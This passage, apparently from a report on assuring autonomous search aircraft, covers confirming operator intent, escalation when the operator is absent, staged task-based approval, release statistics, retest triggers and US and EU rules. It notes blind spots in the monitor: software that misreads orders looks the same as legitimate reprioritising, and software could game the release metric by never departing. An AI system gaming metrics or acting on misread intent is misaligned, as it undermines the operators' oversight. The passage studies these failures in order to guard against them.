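The monitor cannot detect whether the software has misunderstood what the operator wants. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that reorders priorities among several headquarters. It may do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the result looks the same from outside. The search aircraft could likewise postpone lanes 4 to 6 because of a squall or because it has misinterpreted an order to search the north first. In both cases it stays inside its area with plenty of fuel, so nothing triggers the monitor.

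Designers can turn part of an intention into limits. Before acting on an order, the software could display its interpretation as "follow contact 4, at most 3 kilometres beyond the western edge, until 14:20" and wait for the operator to confirm. The monitor can then enforce the distance and the time, but it can't check whether contact 4 is a raft, so that judgement needs its own evidence from trials.

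### When the operator does not answer

Staying inside the area is not enough of a default if the operator has fallen ill or left the console, because the aircraft may soon need another decision. The designers can add a sequence in which the aircraft depends less on people at each step:

1. After one unanswered request, the aircraft continues its search and the screen shows that the request has lapsed.
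2. After two in succession, the software treats the operator as absent and sounds an alarm for a second person, who has two minutes to take over.
3. If nobody takes over, the aircraft flies home across the western edge and sends the coastguard a list of unsearched lanes and the last position of any object it was watching.

The two-minute wait equals the whole margin in the fuel reserve of the earlier example, so an aircraft that has already reached its reserve must go home at once. A long radio call could also make the operator miss two requests, so any action at the console should cancel the alarm.

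Testers can try the sequence by asking operators to walk away at random moments. The second person should be doing other work, since someone waiting for the alarm would take over unrealistically fast.

### Approval task by task

The head of the coastguard can approve the aircraft for some tasks and not others. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification. Testers assess whether a system can perform particular mission tasks, and the authority approves only those with enough evidence. More tasks can be approved over time. The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time to develop and that judging complex decisions is somewhat subjective.

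Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, proposed a similar approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compared such a system to a medical resident. The system's owners first field its least risky capability under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with riskier capabilities, and the owners use these records to help decide whether to give it more freedom.

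The comparison has limits. An examiner who has watched a resident handle ten emergencies can expect some common sense in the eleventh, but has less reason to expect it of software. The approach also depends on supervision in the early stages, when supervisors start to learn that they don't need to watch a reliable machine.

For the search team, a release in stages might look like this.

| Stage | Departures by the western edge | Where the team may work |
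|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator approves each one | Daylight, with a lifeboat in the same area |
| 2 | The aircraft leaves by itself for up to ten minutes, and the operator may recall it | The same |
| 3 | As in stage 2 | Daylight, without a lifeboat |

Departures by the northern edge need approval throughout, and the eastern edge stays closed. Stage 3 would need evidence that the original limit of one failure in 1,000 has been met, and the team may never obtain that evidence. An authority can reasonably leave a system at an early stage permanently.

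### A release rule with a threshold

The rule for moving from stage 1 to stage 2 limits wrong departures. A departure is wrong if a panel of experienced searchers who know how the mission ended judges that it harmed the search. A wrong departure to the west loses at most ten minutes and goes nowhere near the helicopters, so the coastguard accepts up to one in 200.

During stage 1, the software records whether it would have left by itself. If none of about 600 decisions to leave is wrong, the coastguard can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of wrong departures is below one in 200. If one is wrong, the coastguard needs about 950 decisions for the same confidence. If the software chooses a westward departure in one request out of three, 600 decisions take 1,800 requests, or 900 missions at two requests per mission. Six aircraft each flying one mission a day would need five months. All the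 decisions must come from the same version of the software, and the missions must include the range of weather expected in stage 2. The panel should also examine cases in which the software chose to stay and lost a raft, because software could avoid wrong departures by never leaving.

Those records cover only the software, so the rule has a second condition for the operators. Sixty operators each fly a simulated stage 2 mission. Testers freeze the simulation after an unrequested departure and ask the operator where the aircraft is, why it left and which edges still need approval. If all 60 answer correctly, the coastguard can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar operators would too.

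Two wrong departures in any block of 200 return the aircraft to a lower level of autonomy. If the true rate of wrong departures is one in 1,000, this rule is triggered by chance in about 2 per cent of blocks. If the true rate is one in 50, it is triggered in about 91 per cent. A single crossing of the eastern edge stops all departures until engineers have explained it, because the case for use included the claim that no such crossing would occur.

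Lowering the level of autonomy carries its own risk because it returns decisions to operators who may not have made them for months. Until they have had a refresher, the aircraft should stay inside its area instead of returning straight to stage 1. The rule should include this requirement in advance, because people under pressure to keep searching might otherwise skip the refresher.

### What makes the case lapse

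The Department of Defense recommends that testing continue after a system enters service, with measures that include continuous monitoring, repeating realistic scenarios and having a "red team" try to make the system fail. These measures cost money and can interrupt normal work, so the assurance case should state which changes call for a retest, including four that apply to almost any team.

| Change | Sign | Retest |
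|---|---|---|
| Software update | A new version number, or different decisions from the same recorded inputs | Replay recorded missions through both versions and repeat the tests of the monitor. If messages, timing or the screen have changed, run a new trial with operators |
| New group of operators | A different training course, employer or working language, or more late answers in the first month | Measure first responses to surprises in a sample of the new group before they work alone |
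| Changed mission | Night flights, a new area, or more requests per mission than in the trials | Repeat the analysis of handovers, then test the new combinations of conditions |
| Growing reliance | Fewer map checks before approval, faster answers, or fewer refusals of planted bad requests | Plant bad requests on routine flights, retrain operators who approve them, and test again |

Software updates can be frequent, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) names rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. Engineers can reduce retesting by isolating safety-critical code, so that changes elsewhere need only lighter tests. For a team, the safety-critical part has to include the operator's screen, because a new colour for requests could make a tired operator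 miss one, even though it cannot affect the flight controls.

A system that keeps a memory between missions can also change without an update. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that maintains a picture of the situation as one officer relieves another. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Because the version number stays the same, nobody orders a retest. One remedy they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, occasionally feed it a sample of real inputs, and compare its decisions with those of the system in service.

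Growing reliance is harder to recognise. Approval rates rise when the machine improves, but also when operators approve out of habit, so testers cannot tell from the rate alone which has happened. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. Planting bad requests is a clearer test, because testers know that the operator should refuse them. The aircraft must not act on a planted request, even if the operator approves it.

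Testers should compare each month's results with those of the original trial, not only with the previous month's. Suppose operators refused 95 per cent of planted bad requests in the trial, and the refusal rate then fell by one percentage point a month. No single drop would look alarming, but after a year operators would refuse only 83 per cent.

Nobody yet knows, in general, how large a change should trigger a retest, and Richard and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems. When testing cannot remove uncertainty, they recommend setting conditions under which the approval expires and naming an owner for the remaining risk. The search team's case might expire after 12 months even if none of the four signs appears.

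### What official rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within limits of time and place that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or obtain more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the software changes after initial operational testing, the directive calls for regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything.

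These rules require the evidence to cover the operator, but they set no maximum operator error rate or minimum number of trials. They would not apply to the unarmed search aircraft. The Department of Defense still listed the directive among its policies in September 2025.

DoD Manual 5000.101, a separate manual from December 2024, covers the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. An aircraft that only its designers could supervise would not meet that standard. But the department considers its own measures of human-autonomy teaming immature, so a programme may have to test its team without an agreed passing score.

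The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that team with them, and it addresses human factors and software assurance. The agency planned a second proposal to apply these provisions to particular fields of aviation. Neither proposal binds manufacturers until the agency adopts final rules.

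### A smaller office to check the evidence

The US Department of Defense's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently reviews the testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office did redundant work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

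The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the affected office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number of people fell by less than the number of posts. Posts had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes the affected office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route into service.

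The remaining staff told the auditors that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their own background. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though they found no case of this. The staff named electronic warfare as the gap in expertise, so the audit is only indirect evidence about teaming. Still, a smaller office has less of the time and specialist knowledge needed to find weaknesses in an argument about operators.

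The office also restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of US vulnerabilities. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), two members of Congress respond that public reports help ensure critical faults get fixed. The department's concern may be genuine, but the restriction also keeps developers elsewhere from learning which systems passed their early tests and then failed with ordinary users.
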